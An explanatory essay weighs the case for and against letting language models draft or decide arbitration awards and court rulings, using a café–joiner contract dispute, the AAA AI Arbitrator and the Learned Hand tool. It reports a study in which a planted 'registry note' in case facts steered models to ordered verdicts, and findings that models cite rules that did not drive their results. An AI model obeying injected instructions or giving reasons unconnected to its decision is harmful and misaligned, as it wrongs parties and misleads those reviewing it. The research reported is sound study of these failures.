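# Should AI Resolve Disputes and Make Important Decisions? The Case For and Against Delegating Judgement to Language Models

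## What it means to hand a judgement to a language model

Delegating judgement to a language model means letting the model's output settle, or largely settle, a decision that a person would otherwise make. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which take in text and produce text. Arbitrators, judges, employers, doctors and people in private disputes now use them to sort evidence, suggest outcomes and write decisions. The debate over whether they should concerns both how accurate the models are and whether accuracy is the right test.

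A small contract dispute shows the options. A café orders a fitted counter from a joiner at a fixed price. The contract sets a delivery date but no penalty for lateness, and the counter arrives three weeks late. The café seeks compensation for its lost sales. The joiner says the café changed the drawings twice. They agree to let an arbitrator, a private judge whom both sides accept, decide what the joiner owes.

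The arbitrator can give a model four levels of responsibility. At the first, the model summarises the contract, the emails and the two statements in a few pages, and the arbitrator decides from there. At the second, it also proposes a figure, with reasons, but the arbitrator still writes the award. At the third, it drafts the whole award, which the arbitrator reads, may edit, and signs; the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator works this way. At the fourth, the model decides, and its award binds the parties with no human review. The first three are decision support, because a person formally decides.

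A person's job changes when a language model drafts a decision instead of recommending one. An arbitrator who receives a finished draft, for example, edits it instead of writing the decision. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, warned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), a framework for safety-critical work, distinguishes a person who produces a decision using AI material labelled as advice from a person who accepts or revises an AI draft. Both arrangements guarantee that someone with authority released the result, but not that the result is correct.

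How much of the judgement is handed over also depends on when the model drafts. In *The Order of Work*, a judge's plan for using these tools, Schlegel has the software organise the record, then the judge set the direction, and only then unlocks the drafting tools. A model takes over very little if it puts a judge's settled view into prose, but a good deal if it drafts before the judge has a view, and readers can't tell from the signature which happened.

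A model's formal role is a poor guide to how much judgement people hand to it. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) reserves the word "delegation" for cases where someone uses an AI recommendation or framing in a consequential decision with little checking, comparison or thought of their own. By that standard, an arbitrator who copies a model's recommended figure into the award has delegated more than one who asks a model to draft the award and then rejects the draft. Automation bias, the habit of following automated recommendations without adequate checking, is one way that support becomes delegation. It is unclear how often this happens outside experiments because, as Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno acknowledge, most studies record what people intend or report, and few observe what they rely on.

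### How a model arrives at a figure

Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, defines a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of words, built to approximate the text that people actually write. In practice the model works one step at a time. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, to tokens, which are words or pieces of words). The probability of a whole passage is the product of the steps:

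P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until it gives high probability to real human text. This objective does not measure whether a sentence is true or fair. Resnik gives the example of the word "nurse", which text links both to healthcare work and to the pronouns "she" and "her". Working in healthcare is part of the word's meaning, but the pronouns reflect who holds the job today, which a decision-maker should often ignore. The training objective does not distinguish between these two kinds of pattern.

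Next, in post-training, developers shape how the model answers. They commonly do this by collecting people's ratings of its answers and rewarding it for the kind they preferred, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Post-training turns a text predictor into something that answers questions and follows instructions, and it also builds the raters' and developers' ideas of a good answer into the model.

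The model learns about the café's case only from the prompt, which contains the arbitrator's instructions and any documents supplied with them. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) offers evidence from a similar setting on how much the model relies on those documents and how much on what it absorbed from other people's contracts. Arbel and Hoffman took real contracts, hid a clause that the parties had negotiated, described an event that would trigger it, and asked human readers and language models to predict what the clause provided. Practising lawyers recovered 59 per cent of the hidden terms and language models 88 per cent. Arbel and Hoffman attribute about two thirds of the models' success to general expectations of how deals run, and one third to the wording of the particular contract. The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal. When the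 parties had chosen something idiosyncratic, the models were right about 60 per cent of the time, which was still better than every human group.

A model would probably do well at supplying the café's missing lateness term if the two sides intended what most cafés and joiners intend, and noticeably worse if their bargain was unusual. But this prediction goes beyond what the experiment tested, because the experiment hid terms that existed, and the café and the joiner may never have thought about lateness.

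Instructions and evidence reach the model as one stream of text, so a dishonest party can slip instructions into the evidence. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, added a fake "registry note" to the facts of European human rights cases, ordering a finding of violation. Five small open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) gave the ordered verdict in 73 to 96 per cent of cases. Many of those verdicts would have been violations anyway; the note changed the model's own answer in 18.5 to 41.4 per cent. The test did not include larger commercial models, which may resist better. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found that even slight, innocent changes in how a question was put, with the scenario unchanged, greatly changed the answers of models including GPT-4 on questions of legal interpretation.

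The last step is sampling, in which the software around the model draws the next word using the probabilities the model supplies. Two runs can therefore differ at a single word and end in different awards. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely words, and at zero it is supposed to pick the most likely word every time. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) set the temperature to zero and put 500 two-party questions distilled from real cases to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5. The same model sometimes picked different parties when asked an identical question again.

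Those models date from 2024, and the questions were hard. More recent work looks at models that grade other models' answers, a task that differs from resolving disputes but is easy to repeat many times. In that work, stability depends heavily on the choice of model. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) compared four models and found that the share of items on which a model gave inconsistent judgements over repeated runs varied about fortyfold. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports 86 per cent consistency within a single model and 76 per cent agreement between different ones. An arbitrator's choice of model may matter more than the number of times they run it.

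### Why the written reasons need not explain the result

An award normally comes with reasons, and a model will write those too, often fluently, by the same word-by-word process that produces the figure. If the model gives the figure first, the explanation cannot have produced it. If the reasoning comes first, it becomes part of the text from which the model generates the figure, but the figure may still depend on something else in the file. Resnik remarks in a footnote that a system's answer to why it did something has no necessary connection with the actual cause.

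Sadhu and colleagues tested this on legal reasons. They required models to name the rule behind each verdict, then swapped the rule for an unrelated one, kept the facts the same, and checked whether the verdict changed. One of their tasks used confidentiality agreements, where the rule is a contract clause. Two clauses can properly lead to the same answer, so the fairest check is the twelve cases in which the correct answers differ. A model that applied the clause correctly would change its verdict in all twelve. The six models on this task, all small by current standards (at most 14 billion parameters), changed theirs in 50 to 67 per cent of them. Some of those changes may have had nothing to do with the clause, because merely rewording the question flipped 14 to 23 per cent of verdicts on the human rights cases.

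The experiment covered only twelve cases, and its exact rates should not be assumed to apply to the strongest systems. But it does distinguish citing a clause from relying on it, which a reader cannot do from the award alone. Readers can't rely much on thoroughness either. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), human annotators scored 60 model analyses of European human rights cases, and the comprehensiveness of an analysis had almost no correlation with whether the model had correctly predicted the court's ruling (r = 0.08). The café and the joiner can still check a model's argument against the contract and the emails, but they would be unwise to assume that it shows how the model arrived at its figure.

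### How this differs from a risk score

Courts used algorithms before language models, mostly in American criminal justice. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews risk scores such as COMPAS, a commercial product, and the Public Safety Assessment. These use a short list of recorded facts, such as age, charges and criminal history, to predict one recorded outcome, such as rearrest or failure to appear in court. The Public Safety Assessment has nine factors, with weights that seem to come from an ordinary statistical regression, rounded to whole numbers for easier scoring. The judge then decides on bail, whereas a language model can take in any text and write the bail decision itself.

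Because the outcome is recorded, researchers can check the score against it. One review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite rated six pretrial tools between 0.64 and 0.73 on a measure of how well they separate people who go on to fail from people who do not, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Even these data are incomplete, since nobody observes what a jailed defendant would have done on release. In the café case, no later event will reveal the right figure. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the appropriateness of a damages award as an example of something intrinsically difficult to measure. Arbel and Hoffman avoided this difficulty by hiding terms they already knew, but an arbitrator has no known answer to check against.

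A formula also returns the same score for the same inputs. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, builds on this in arguing that algorithms remove noise and may reduce bias, though he grants that they can also perpetuate discrimination. In the Blog of the APA's *the use of algorithms in society* (2023), he explains that a bail algorithm outperformed judges because it was less biased and had no noise. That explanation fits a formula, but a language model whose answers vary between runs needs separate evidence that it has these advantages.

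### Bias, noise and the café's award

Bias here means error that leans the same way across cases, including error that disadvantages a group. Noise means unwanted variation between decisions on the same facts. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who wrote the book *Noise* with Olivier Sibony and Sunstein, gave the relation between them in an interview with Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*:

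mean squared error = bias² + noise²

To prove this, we write each error as the average error plus a deviation from that average. When we square this sum and average over all the decisions, the cross term vanishes because the deviations sum to zero.

Now suppose the correct award to the café is 100 (hundreds of dollars, say), and five arbitrators each decide the same file alone.

| Award | Error | Squared error | Distance from the average award | Squared distance |
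|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | −30 | 900 | −34 | 1,156 |
| 90 | −10 | 100 | −14 | 196 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | −4 | 16 |
| 120 | +20 | 400 | +16 | 256 |
| 140 | +40 | 1,600 | +36 | 1,296 |
| Average: 104 | +4 | 600 | 0 | 584 |

The arbitrators' bias is 4, so bias squared is 16. Noise squared is 584, and the two add up to the mean squared error of 600. A model that awards 80 on every run has a bias of minus 20, no noise, and a mean squared error of 400. On this measure the model is closer to the truth than an arbitrator drawn at random from the five.

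The model also awards the café too little every time. Of the human arbitrators' five possible awards, two are too low, one is right and two are too high. Across a thousand such disputes, the humans would award claimants 4,000 too much in total, while the model would award them 20,000 too little. A large building firm that is always the defendant would soon notice the difference.

The model's lead also depends on squaring the errors. If we average the distances from 100 instead, the arbitrators and the model tie at 20. Squaring makes the single award of 140 count for more than all the arbitrators' other misses together. That is reasonable if large errors do disproportionate harm, but somebody has to decide that they do. Averaging several judgements can also reduce noise, but it doesn't remove bias. The five arbitrators' awards average 104, which is nearly right, while five runs of the model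 still average 80. However, the parties to a dispute of this size can rarely afford five arbitrators.

Noise is also easier to detect than bias. Kahneman recommends a noise audit, which gives the same realistic case to several people who do the same job and measures the spread of their answers, without anyone needing to know the correct one. When an insurance company tried it, executives expected its underwriters to differ by about 10 per cent, but the figure was nearer 55. Bias can only be measured against the correct answer, which nobody has in a real dispute. A trial comparing arbitrators with a model will therefore tend to show the model's consistency but not its bias. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies the same framework to radiotherapy, notes that a psychological bias counts as statistical bias when decision-makers share it and as noise when it differs between them,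 so one arbitrator's grudge against cafés adds mostly to the noise.

The figures for the model are invented, but a study found a similar pattern in real models. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) put 25 questions about legally reasonable quantities to 26 language models, twenty times each, and surveyed 500 people on the same scenarios. One question was how many weeks a building project may reasonably run past its completion date. The models' answers broadly tracked the human ones but varied less, and they tended to favour the government and corporations more than people's answers did. The prompts were minimal and told the models not to reason, and lay opinion is not necessarily correct, so the results show a lean relative to people but do not establish that the models were wrong.

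People who accept all of this arithmetic can still take three different positions. Supporters of delegation point to 400 against 600, add that a model is cheap and less easily swayed by which party is more likeable, and would hand over more cases like the café's. Critics of the models' statistical outputs focus on the minus 20. If the lean comes from the training text and the post-training, it affects every café that goes to that model, and the model's usual answer becomes the standard one. Others hold that some decisions belong to a person who must answer for them, however accurate the machine, and they would object even to a model that awarded exactly 100 every time.

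## Where language models already draft awards and court rulings

The café and the joiner could already take their dispute to a service built around a language model. The American Arbitration Association, a not-for-profit body that administers private disputes, launched its AI Arbitrator in November 2025. The launch announcement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), limited the service to two-party construction cases decided from documents, without a hearing. The association now offers it for other commercial cases too, according to its *AI Arbitrator* page. The National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) reported that the service took claims of up to $25,000 as of May 2026.

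### How the AI Arbitrator handles a case

Both sides must opt in. If the joiner refuses, the case goes to ordinary arbitration. By opting in, they consent to a preliminary AI decision that a human arbitrator then reviews, revises and issues, according to Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026). The café uploads its position statement, the contract, the emails and any legal authorities. The software picks out the café's claims and writes a description of each exhibit, which the café can edit. The joiner then does the same in reply. After a check for conflicts of interest, the software selects a human arbitrator from the association's roster, and either party may object.

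The model then summarises the whole case, with a timeline and a list of the main issues. Both parties check the summary, so the joiner can point out if it leaves out the second change to the drawings. The arbitrator reads the summary and the parties' comments, edits the list of issues and confirms the structure of the analysis. The model analyses each issue, the arbitrator can give feedback on the analysis, and the model drafts an award. The arbitrator revises the draft as needed and issues it.

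The American Arbitration Association shows the parties the summaries and the final award, but not the model's analysis of the issues or its draft. The joiner can therefore correct the model if it misreads an email, but can't object to a poor inference from an email it read correctly until the award is final. Neither side can find out whether the arbitrator changed the figure in the draft.

This is the third level of delegation, in which a model drafts and a person edits and signs. The arbitrator has somewhat more control than that suggests, because they can change the questions before the model answers them. The Scottish law firm Brodies says instead, in *Could AI Adjudicators Become A Reality?* (2026), that the human takes control only once the draft exists, but the association's description is probably the better guide to its process. In both accounts, the model proposes an answer before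 the arbitrator has to settle on a direction. Schlegel's plan for judges guards against this by requiring the judge to do so before the model drafts. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, worries that arbitrators could become reviewers of the software's output instead of independent adjudicators.

The association trained the system on more than 1,500 past construction awards and refined it with expert input, according to Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025). This training teaches a model how the association's arbitrators have usually ruled, which suits parties who want the usual treatment. But Arbel and Hoffman found that models did worse on unusual bargains, and past awards may not help much with those. Gorer adds that arbitration awards are often confidential, so the training set may be incomplete or selective. Outsiders can't easily check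 whether the awards favour contractors over their customers, for example.

### Savings without a published record

The association estimates that the AI Arbitrator cuts costs by 35 to 45 per cent and time by 20 to 25 per cent, compared with its traditional documents-only arbitrations. It has also said that time falls from 60–75 days to 30–45, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*. The two sets of time figures don't fit together well, since going from 75 days to 45 saves 40 per cent and going from 60 to 30 saves 50 per cent. The law firm Akin, in *International Arbitration*, describes the day counts as the association's projection and the percentages as the reported results of trials.

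Neither set of figures came from finished cases. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the service had not issued its first award by March 2026, partly because both parties have to agree to use it, and the association was already quoting its percentages by then. The figures are best read as a provider's estimates of its own product. They also don't show where the savings come from. The parties lose little if the arbitrator spends less time writing, but they lose some of the review that is supposed to protect them if the arbitrator spends less time reading the contract and the emails.

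The most useful figures would be how often arbitrators change the drafts and by how much. In early December 2026, the association's page for the service gave neither the share of drafts changed nor the number of cases decided. A low share would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that the drafts are good or that arbitrators aren't checking them closely.

The American Arbitration Association (2026) also sells access to the same system before a dispute begins. Its Resolution Simulator, announced in March 2026, takes one party's submissions and returns a non-binding simulated decision. The café could use it to decide whether to bring a claim or what settlement to accept. The café would formally delegate nothing by doing this, but if it settled for the simulated figure, the model would have done much to resolve the dispute from only one side's submissions.

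The Simulator may also help some parties more than others. The law firm Dechert, in *Arbitration* (2026), advises parties to organise their submissions "with AI readability in mind" and suggests testing the documents on the Simulator. A building firm with fifty disputes a year could learn which phrasings tend to get favourable results from the model that will draft its awards, while the café would have only one dispute to learn from. No source reports a firm doing this, but the worry is realistic because small changes of wording can shift a model's answers on legal questions.

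So far the opt-in rule has kept the service small. Existing contracts that name the association's rules don't commit anyone to the AI Arbitrator, according to the National Law Review. But parties can agree to it in advance, and the association expects to expand into consumer and employment cases, where one side usually writes the contract. An employee who signs a standard contract with a clause accepting the AI Arbitrator would have opted in formally, but with little real choice.

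### How courts and other arbitration bodies have responded

The National Law Review reported in May 2026 that no court had yet ruled on whether an award from an AI-assisted process is enforceable. In the American case LaPaglia v. Valve, a party had already asked a court to decide whether an arbitrator who drafts with AI has outsourced the job. In June, Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* described an apparently novel Canadian decision that set aside an award for overreliance on AI. The article also raised the question of how anyone could detect such reliance when the award contains no obvious fabrications. The association's customers know that a model wrote the draft, but they can't tell how much the arbitrator relied on it.

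A newer Canadian service gives the model more of the decision than the American one, in which the arbitrator edits the issues and finalises the award. In August 2026 ADR Chambers (2026), a dispute resolution company in Toronto, launched aiADR for small claims, which it promises to resolve for a fixed fee in less than two months. The company says the software identifies the issues, makes findings of fact and law, and reaches a decision. A human arbitrator then checks that the reasoning is sound before the company releases the award. This puts aiADR between the third level and the fourth, at which no human reviews the award. Checking the reasoning is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because a model can cite a rule that had no influence on its verdict.

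Other bodies have been more cautious. Brodies had seen no formal adoption of AI in British decision-making by October 2026, and notes that widely used rules and contracts for construction disputes require the adjudicator to be a natural person. The International Chamber of Commerce, which runs one of the main systems of international arbitration, is preparing a framework that would permit AI tools for efficiency but leave the decision with the arbitrator, according to *ICC AI Protocol Seeks To Preserve Arbitrators' Authority* (Bolado, 2026).

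### Learned Hand in American courts

Parties choose arbitration, but a defendant in court usually has no say in how the judge works. Several American courts now use or test Learned Hand, a drafting tool from a company of the same name. Shlomo Klapper, a former federal appeals court clerk, founded the company in 2024. CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026) reports that the tool combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It summarises motions (requests for a ruling on a point in a case), researches the law and drafts orders. It can also use samples of a judge's writing to match the judge's style.

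A checking process called Deep Verify compares every sentence of a draft order with the case law it cites, and judges can follow links to the sources. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*, Klapper described it as a guard against invented precedents. It should help with that, but a draft can still cite real cases accurately and reach the wrong result, for instance by giving too little weight to a case that supports the other side.

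The level of delegation depends on the court. In Riverside County, California, seven court attorneys have access to the tool under a $10,000 agreement and mainly use it to write research memos for judges. The court says it does not use the tool for tentative rulings, the provisional decisions that California judges often give before a hearing. This is the first level, or the second when a memo recommends an outcome. In Los Angeles County, six civil judges and their research attorneys have had the tool since February 2026 under a contract worth about $314,000. They use it for research and summaries, and to help draft tentative rulings, which is the third level.

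The Michigan Supreme Court has used Learned Hand since the summer of 2025 to review applications for permission to appeal, including in criminal cases, according to a court spokesman. It is unclear from the spokesman's description whether the tool only summarises the applications or also recommends which to accept, so its place on the scale is uncertain. The difference matters because refusing permission can end a case. Klapper says courts in ten states use the tool.

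It is also uncertain whether the Los Angeles judges use the tool on live cases. A court spokesperson told CalMatters that the court tests it only on motions judges have already decided and is months or years from putting such a tool into service. But the contract allows tests on live cases, and neither California court would say whether the people suing know that the court is testing the tool on their cases.

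Los Angeles judges must review and edit an AI-generated draft before they adopt it as a tentative ruling. As court officials describe this duty, anything from fixing two typing errors to rewriting the reasoning counts as editing. Both Californian courts' policies require disclosure only when generative AI has written an entire document, so a judge who edits the draft as required does not have to disclose that AI was used. State rules ask judges to consider disclosing their use of AI but do not require it.

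The main objection within the Los Angeles legal community is that judges see the draft too early. Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, told the Los Angeles Times that a suggested ruling greatly influences judges who have not yet taken a position. A judge outside the pilot, speaking anonymously, said that even a rejected draft becomes the "reference point" for later decisions. Both are worried about anchoring, the tendency of people's judgements to stay close to a number or draft they saw beforehand.

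The court replies that judges have always had help from law clerks and research attorneys. That is a fair answer to the concern about anchoring, since Hochman himself said that a clerk's draft has the same influence. But a clerk's mistakes affect one judge's cases, whereas a fault in Learned Hand could affect every court that uses it. Hochman still thinks AI could save judges time on repetitive civil motions.

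### The route to criminal cases

The Los Angeles contract includes a plan for testing the tool in the criminal, family and probate divisions. In criminal cases, the plan covers motions to suppress, which ask the judge to keep evidence out of a trial, and motions for post-conviction relief, which ask the court to reconsider a conviction or sentence. Hochman called both incredibly important, because a mistake could send an innocent person to prison or free a guilty one. David Slayton, the court's chief executive, says the tool will stay in the civil division until the court's leadership is comfortable using it elsewhere.

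The most contentious possible use involves California's Racial Justice Act, a 2020 law that lets people challenge a conviction or sentence as racially biased. One Los Angeles judge told CalMatters that at a lunch in March 2026, two judges who lead the criminal branch said the tool could help with these petitions. According to this judge, it would generate tentative decisions on whether to deny a petition or let it proceed. The judge called the idea outrageous and said it would impose one-size-fits-all justice on people with their own histories. Klapper and Slayton deny planning this, though a court spokesperson confirmed that the contract permits it. In Riverside, Klapper had named the Act in an email as one example of the burdensome work the tool might take on.

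Klapper told CalMatters that he does not claim his tool is free of bias, only that people can measure its bias, which he sees as an advantage over human judges. The argument has some force, but it depends on someone testing the tool and sharing the results. The company says it tests for bias and accuracy, but it had published no results by late May 2026. The Los Angeles court says it reviews the tool every quarter and holds it to the standards it expects of law clerks, such as accurate research and sound analysis. Riverside has set no criteria for expanding the tool's use.

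The court could first test the tool on motions that judges have already decided, counting how often its draft reaches the judge's result. That would be informative for routine civil motions but a poor test for Racial Justice Act petitions. Those petitions claim that bias affected the original case, and a tool that had learned to agree with past decisions could score well by repeating that bias.

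## The case for delegating decisions to models

Supporters of delegation want models compared with the judges and arbitrators who decide now, including the cost and delay of using them. Human decision-makers treat similar cases differently and let irrelevant facts influence them. Researchers can test a model for these faults more thoroughly than they can test a judge. Models are also cheap enough to use for disputes that nobody settles now, and they can answer every point the parties raise. Some of these claims support only giving the judge an assistant, while others, if true, support replacing the judge.

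### Human inconsistency

Judges' sentences can be influenced by a number they believe is random. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) gave lawyers the file of an invented case in which a woman had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. The participants threw dice to set the prosecutor's demand and then sentenced her. The researchers had loaded the dice to give either three or nine months on probation. Participants who threw nine passed longer sentences than those who threw three, although 79 per cent of all participants said the demand was irrelevant to their decision.

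The participants who threw dice were junior lawyers, but *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) also describes a companion experiment on practising judges and prosecutors with an average of thirteen years' experience. The prosecutor's sentencing demand shifted their sentences even though they had read that it was a random number. Across these studies, experienced judges were as biased as junior lawyers and more certain of their answers.

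The anchoring effect can be large. In an experiment from Mussweiler, Englich and Strack's *Anchoring effect*, judges who considered a demand of 34 months gave sentences almost eight months longer than judges who considered a demand of 12 months for the same crime. Both demands came from a computer science student. The cases were on paper, and a full hearing might weaken the effect. Studies of real court files also find that judges follow prosecutors' demands, but a real demand may reflect a sensible view of the crime, so following it isn't necessarily a mistake.

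Asylum decisions show how much human decision-makers can differ. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed American records, including 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges. In Miami, a Colombian applicant had a 5 per cent chance of winning asylum before one judge and an 88 per cent chance before another in the same building. In one regional asylum office, some officers granted asylum to no Chinese applicants, while others granted it to as many as 68 per cent.

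The applicants had different stories, so these figures don't compare decisions on identical facts. But each immigration court assigns its cases at random, as TRAC's *Asylum Disparities Persist, Regardless of Court Location and Nationality* explains, so judges in the same court should see a similar mix. Chance can't explain a gap like Miami's once each judge has heard many cases. Suppose half of all applicants deserve asylum and a judge hears 100 cases. The standard error of that judge's grant rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points, so rates of 5 and 88 per cent would each be more than seven standard errors from the expected 50.

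A famous study of parole hearings is weaker evidence. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges. The judges granted about 65 per cent of prisoners' requests at the start of each session and nearly none by the end, and the rate returned to about 65 per cent after a food break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that making repeated decisions tires judges, who then refuse requests by default. They argued that case order couldn't explain the pattern, because the order depended on when the prisoners' lawyers arrived, and the judges chose their breaks without knowing which cases came next.

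Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, interviewed hearing participants and learned that the order of cases was not random. The boards tried to finish one prison's cases before a break, and prisoners without lawyers usually went last. They won 15 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for those with lawyers. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline in favourable rulings remained after they allowed for legal representation.

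*The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) then offered an explanation that requires no bias. Successful requests took 7.4 minutes on average and unsuccessful ones 5.2. Glöckner simulated a judge who makes no errors but won't start a case that would run past the meal break. This judge tends to leave longer cases, which succeed more often, until after the break, so the success rate falls steeply before it, much as in the real data. The simulation doesn't prove that the Israeli judges worked this way, and the drop was much smaller (about 15 per cent) when the simulated judge couldn't foresee a case's length. Still, supporters of delegation would do better to rely on the dice and the asylum records.

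### What consistency would fix

Ramji-Nogales and colleagues argue that deciding similar cases alike is fairer to the parties and stops a person's liberty from depending on one official's preferences. Consistency also helps people settle. If the café and the joiner could predict the award, they would have less reason to pay for an arbitration.

But consistency is no virtue if the answer is wrong. A model that refused every Colombian applicant would end the disparity in Miami, but it would also refuse everyone with a good claim. The asylum records show that the judges can't all be right, but not which ones are. A developer who trained a model on those decisions would have to choose a grant rate, and there is no particular reason to think the average of the 225 judges would be correct.

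Some models also give different answers to the same question, so the consistency of any given model is uncertain. Inconsistency among judges also has other remedies. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues recommend better training and stronger, more independent appeals. Englich suggests letting the defence give its closing argument before the prosecutor, so that the prosecutor's proposed sentence doesn't influence the defence's.

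If human inconsistency justifies using a model, it justifies giving the model more than an advisory role, because a judge who receives a recommendation can still be swayed by the same things as before. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a tool that predicts better than judges may not improve decisions when judges use it as advice. In their review, risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, partly because judges often override them.

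A model's advice could still make judges' sentences more similar through anchoring. If a random number can influence the sentence a judge gives, a model's figure probably can too. Judges who all saw the same figure would give sentences closer to it, including when the figure was wrong.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's framework shows that removing noise from a decision can also remove relevant information. They write a risk score's prediction as f(X), where X is the recorded facts, and a judge's as g(X, U, ε). U stands for relevant facts that the score lacks, such as signs of remorse, and ε for distractions such as fatigue or a defendant's manner. A simple score leaves out both ε and U. A language model can read witness statements and letters, so it may recover some of U, but those documents can also contain irrelevant details that affect its answer.

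### Testing a model for bias

Someone who suspects that a model favours large firms can give it the café's file 200 times, then another 200 times, changing only the description of the café to a national chain. If awards on the same file have a standard deviation of $2,000, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $2,000 × √(2/200), or $200, so a bias of $600 would be clearly detectable.

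Nobody can run this test on an arbitrator, who would recognise the file the second time. For the same reason, Englich and colleagues had to give the high and low sentencing demands to different people. Their experiments measure the average effect on a group but can't show how far any one judge was swayed. Klapper's defence of Learned Hand relies on this difference between group and individual effects.

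Carissa Chen, an economics doctoral student, ran such a test on a scale that no group of judges would tolerate. She put 100 interpretive questions to 16 commercial models in more than 800,000 queries, according to Harvard Law School's account of a panel on AI and legal interpretation. Irrelevant information affected the answers. Telling a model that red is the best colour in the world influenced its answer to whether a tomato is a vegetable. The study therefore supports the claim that people can test models, but undermines the claim that models ignore irrelevant facts.

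Like a noise audit, the swap test works without anyone knowing the correct award. But for the same reason, it can miss a bias that affects both versions. If the model gives every claimant $2,000 too little, the café and the chain will receive equally low awards and the test will not reveal the error. Testers can also check only for biases they think of.

Correcting a bias is harder than finding it. Chen found that a commercial model might answer the same question differently a few months later, so a test result may not hold for the model used for next year's cases. She also pointed to evidence that changes in training data can alter answers to unrelated questions, so a developer who retrains a model to stop it favouring chains would have to repeat the other tests.

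Testing a model is more useful the less a person changes its output. Four hundred test runs show what the model would propose for the café, but they show what the café would receive only if the model decides alone or the arbitrator leaves its drafts unchanged. Human review may correct a biased draft, but nobody can test the reviewer in the same way. This is an argument for full delegation, provided that the model version in use is the one that passed the test.

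### Disputes that nobody decides

Many people with a good claim never get a decision because it would cost more than it is worth. Ignoring costs that the loser might repay, bringing a claim pays only if

p × V > c

where V is the amount in dispute, p is the claimant's chance of winning it and c is the cost of getting a decision. If the café has a 60 per cent chance and a decision costs it $3,000, it should drop any claim below $5,000. A saving of 40 per cent, in line with the American Arbitration Association's estimate for its AI Arbitrator, would reduce the cost to $1,800 and the smallest worthwhile claim to $3,000. A service with no human arbitrator might charge the café $60, and then a claim of just over $100 would be worth bringing. Apart from the association's estimate these figures are invented, but they show why the access argument favours full delegation for small claims. As long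 as a person must read every file, that person's fee sets a minimum price.

The case for using a model is also stronger when people lack access to a human decision-maker. An arbitrator may well be more accurate than a model, but a café that can't afford an arbitrator gets nothing, so it would be better off with a model that awards somewhat too little. Delay can strengthen the case in a similar way. Brazil's courts have an estimated backlog of 80 million cases, according to Harvard Law School, and the country increasingly uses algorithms to process claims.

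The joiner might see this differently. If the café's claim is bad, the joiner should pay nothing, which is what happens when the café can't afford to sue. Cheap decisions will produce some wrong awards against people whom nobody would otherwise have pursued. If an appeal to a human costs $3,000, nobody will appeal against a wrong award of $500, so the cheapest decisions would get the least checking. A service could pay for some appeals itself, but that would use up part of the saving.

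The access argument is also much weaker where the state has to decide anyway, as it does with asylum claims. Many asylum applicants lack good legal help, and Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found that the quality of an applicant's representation greatly affected the chance of winning. A model that helped applicants prepare their cases might do a lot of good without deciding anything.

### Fuller reasons and a summary the parties can correct

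Busy judges often explain very little. The parole judges in Danziger and colleagues' study spent about six minutes on each case, and their written refusals averaged 47 words. A model can respond to every issue in a file. When the American Arbitration Association (2025) first announced the AI Arbitrator, it promised "explainable recommendations". The parties can also correct the model's summary, whereas a judge who misreads an email may not give the joiner a chance to point out the mistake until after the ruling.

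These benefits are real, but they support using models only for advice. Once the café and the joiner have agreed on a summary, a human arbitrator can decide from it just as well as a model can. The arbitrator could also check their award against the model's list of issues to make sure it leaves nothing out. The longer explanation may not reflect what produced the result. A prisoner given two pages instead of 47 words would know more about the supposed grounds for refusal and might spot a mistake more easily, but the refusal would be no more likely to be correct.

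### Newsom's proposal for ordinary meaning

Kevin Newsom, a judge on the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, has proposed a narrow use of models in reading legal texts. As a textualist, he gives the words of a law the ordinary meaning they had when it was written. In Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co. (2024), he considered whether an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". When dictionaries didn't settle the question, he and his law clerk, Alana Frederick, asked ChatGPT, mostly for fun at first, and he came to think the exercise had some value.

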